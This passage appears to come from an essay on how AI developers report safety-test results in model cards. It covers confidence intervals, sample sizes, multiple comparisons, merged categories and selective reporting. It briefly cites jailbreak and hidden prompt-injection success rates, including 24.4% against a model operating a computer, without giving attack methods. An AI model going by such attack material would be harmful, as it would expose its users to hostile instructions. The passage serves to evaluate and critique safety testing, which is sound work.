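Testing each model only against its predecessor can also miss a gradual decline. On deliberately hard prompts about sexual content involving minors, four successive Instant models scored 92.4%, 90.8%, 84.5% and 81.0%, so the failure rate rose from 7.6% to 19.0%. OpenAI tested only the last drop, which was not statistically significant. A second test against the best earlier model would show whether chance could explain the overall rise.

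In the same card, OpenAI concluded that models did not differ on a bias test because the confidence intervals for their scores overlapped. This is a common mistake. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates differ by 3.9 standard errors, but a difference of 2.8 is already significant. A confidence interval for the difference between the scores avoids the problem.

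OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to meeting the list. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, regenerated the last response with the new model, and labelled the results automatically. It states that the conversations were a random sample of ChatGPT conversations without images or audio, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also discloses using a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten unchanged categories, that could produce at least one false alarm in up to 65% of reports. The test found two changes: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

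To measure the simulation's own error, OpenAI also regenerated GPT-5.5's responses with GPT-5.5 and compared the rates with those in the original conversations. The typical discrepancy was a factor of 1.2. Some discrepancy is unavoidable when violations are few, so OpenAI calculated how much chance alone would produce. If the two datasets contain a and b violations and the true rates are equal, the ratio of the measured rates will fall within a factor of

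e^(1.645 × √(1/a + 1/b))

about 90% of the time. With 200 violations on each side, the factor is 1.18. With five on each side it is 2.8, so a rate could nearly triple without any change in the model. Printing this factor beside every rare category would take one extra column.

OpenAI did not say how many conversations it simulated. For the rise in sexual content to be statistically significant, it would have needed at least about 80,000 responses from each model. At that minimum, its harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 would come from about seven responses, with a 95% interval from about 3.5 to 18 per 100,000. The real sample may have been much larger, which would make the rate more precise than readers can tell.

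In September 2026, OpenAI published 95% intervals for GPT-6 Astra's scores on a fixed set of jailbreaks, though it describes none for the scores by category. The intervals are an improvement, but they cover only chance variation on that kind of prompt. Samadi cites Google DeepMind research that tested 24 combinations of defence and attack. In 16 of them, attackers who adapted to the defence did at least as well as those who did not. OpenAI also keeps a change log, where it recorded that a misconfigured test had given wrong health scores.

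Anthropic's summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives more counts. The model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections, so readers can calculate an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for similar requests. It refused one of 300 legitimate requests (0.33%).

Other figures in the summary are harder to interpret. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, which Anthropic describes as slightly below Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%) and above Opus 5.5 (81.0%). The test has 61 requests, each run ten times. If all 610 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about three points either side. If a model always responded the same way to the same request, the interval would be about nine points either side. The order of the three models could therefore be due to chance, although results for each request might show whether it is.

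In a test with 112 harmful computer tasks, Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%. No whole number of refusals out of 112 gives 82.6%, since 92 would be 82.1% and 93 would be 83.0%. Anthropic may have run the tasks more than once, given partial credit or left some tasks out, and each possibility would need a different confidence interval.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives the least information. It says that the results come from automated tests and reports only the change from an earlier model. A one-point improvement could mean that the failure rate fell from 2% to 1%, which halves the number of failures, or from 20% to 19%, which reduces it by only 5%.

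Google published much more about Gemini 4 in October 2026, including the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, still found many scores impossible to interpret, and accused Google of switching between two earlier models so that the new one always won the comparison. Even if three models are equally safe, the newest has a two in three chance of outscoring at least one of the other two, so a developer should name the comparison model before running the tests.

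A report can state the size and makeup of its test set in two sentences, as Google's *ShieldGemma model card* does for a classifier of harmful images. The card lists about 500 synthetic examples per policy and gives the share that are harmful, which is 39% for sexual content, 67% for dangerous content and 32% for violence. Readers need the harmful share because the classifier's precision will be much lower in real use if harmful images are rarer there than in the test.

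### Publish, merge or withhold

When a category has too few cases, the developer can publish the weak estimate, merge the category with a similar one or leave the figure out.

Weak estimates are worth publishing because other people can combine them. One failure in 25 cases gives a Wilson interval from 0.7% to 19.5%. If four teams test the same model on 25 comparable prompts each and find one failure each, the combined interval is 1.6% to 9.8%. Nobody can calculate this if all four teams withhold their results as too imprecise. Publishing everything also prevents a developer from citing "too little data" to leave out only the bad results.

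The main risk is that people will quote the percentage without the interval and call a category "100% safe" in a headline because it had no failures in 15 cases.

Merging categories gives a larger sample and can make sense for other reasons. OpenAI merged its harassment and hate tests because they overlapped, and gave merged scores for the older models too, so readers can still compare models. But a merged score can hide changes in the original categories. Suppose an old model fails on 4 of 60 hate prompts and 24 of 140 harassment prompts, while a new model fails on 12 and 16. Both models fail on 28 of the 200 prompts overall, although failures on hate prompts have tripled.

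An average can hide large differences between categories, as it does in Anthropic's tests of instructions that attackers hide in content such as web pages. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases overall, but in 0.2% of cases for coding and 24.4% for tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Anthropic reported all three figures, and a developer that merges categories should also report the figure for each one. It should decide which categories to merge before seeing the results, based on what the policies cover.

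Withholding a figure is clearly right when one side of a comparison has no data, because the change cannot be estimated. When data are merely scarce, withholding the figure prevents false precision but creates two problems. The rarest categories are often the most dangerous, so figures will tend to be missing where readers most need them, and many readers will take a blank to mean that nothing is wrong. The developer also controls how many prompts it runs, so it could avoid publishing an embarrassing figure by keeping a test small.

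Fixed minimum sample sizes make this worse. Under a minimum of 100 cases, a developer would withhold a result of 30 failures in 99, even though its interval of 22% to 40% clearly indicates a serious problem. Kireyev's study required at least 500 refusals, which excluded a group whose interval was narrower than those of some groups that passed. But nobody can adjust a fixed minimum to suit the result, and any replacement needs to keep that property.

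### Listing every category and marking the weak ones

A workable compromise is to list every category, print its counts, and decide how to describe the result by comparing its interval with the highest failure rate the developer decided in advance to tolerate. The table assumes this limit is 10%.

| Failures | 95% interval | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 11% to 47% | Above the limit |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16% | Inconclusive |
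| 2 of 100 | 0.6% to 7% | Below the limit |

A developer following this rule publishes an alarming result even if the sample is small, but needs a larger sample before publishing a reassuring one. It leaves inconclusive categories out of rankings and never calls them "comparable" or "safe". If a category has no responses from the old model, the developer prints the new model's result and writes "cannot be estimated" in the column for the change.

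The rule works only if the limit is public before the test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that readers could not tell what higher score on Anthropic's biological risk tests would have triggered the next threshold. Different limits may suit different categories, since a tolerable rate of rude replies would be far too high for instructions on making weapons. A developer testing many categories should also correct for multiple comparisons or retest the ones that raise an alarm.

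Developers could still leave a category inconclusive for years. To make that visible, each inconclusive entry should list the data that would resolve it. For a failure-rate limit of 10%, 35 cases with no failures would be enough, but a model with a true failure rate of 2% would pass that test only 49% of the time. With 69 cases and up to two failures allowed, it would pass 84% of the time. The developer has to choose the number of cases before collecting the data, since adding prompts until the result looks good would invalidate the interval. For a missing comparison, the data needed could be the old model's answers to the same prompts, or its answers to a small random share of traffic. If an entry lists the same data in three successive reports, readers will know that the developer has not collected it.

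### One row, reported badly and then well

Suppose a developer publishes this row for an invented model:

| Category | Safe responses | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 95% | Down 50% |

The same data could appear like this:

| Category | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Fall in failure rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 8 of 80 (10%; 5% to 19%) | 4 of 80 (5%; 2% to 12%) | 5 points (−3 to +13) | Inconclusive, both for the 10% limit and for the change |

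A note under the table would supply the rest:

The developer drew 80 English conversations at random, one per user, from those that its classifier flagged as extremism in August, so the results do not cover conversations that the classifier missed. Both models responded once to the last message in every conversation, with no outside filters. People graded all 160 responses, confirming 11 of the 14 failures that the judge had reported and finding one that it had missed. The new model fixed six of the old model's failures and introduced two. The intervals are Wilson intervals for each model and Newcombe's paired interval for the difference, at the 95% level. Extremism was one of 12 categories, and the developer excluded none. It chose the categories, sample sizes, comparison model and 10% limit before testing. Borrowing from the other 11 categories gives the new model an estimated failure rate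 of 4.2% (1.5% to 8.3%). The whole interval is below the limit only because of the borrowed data. Detecting an improvement of this size with 80% probability would take about 310 conversations, before any correction for the 12 comparisons.
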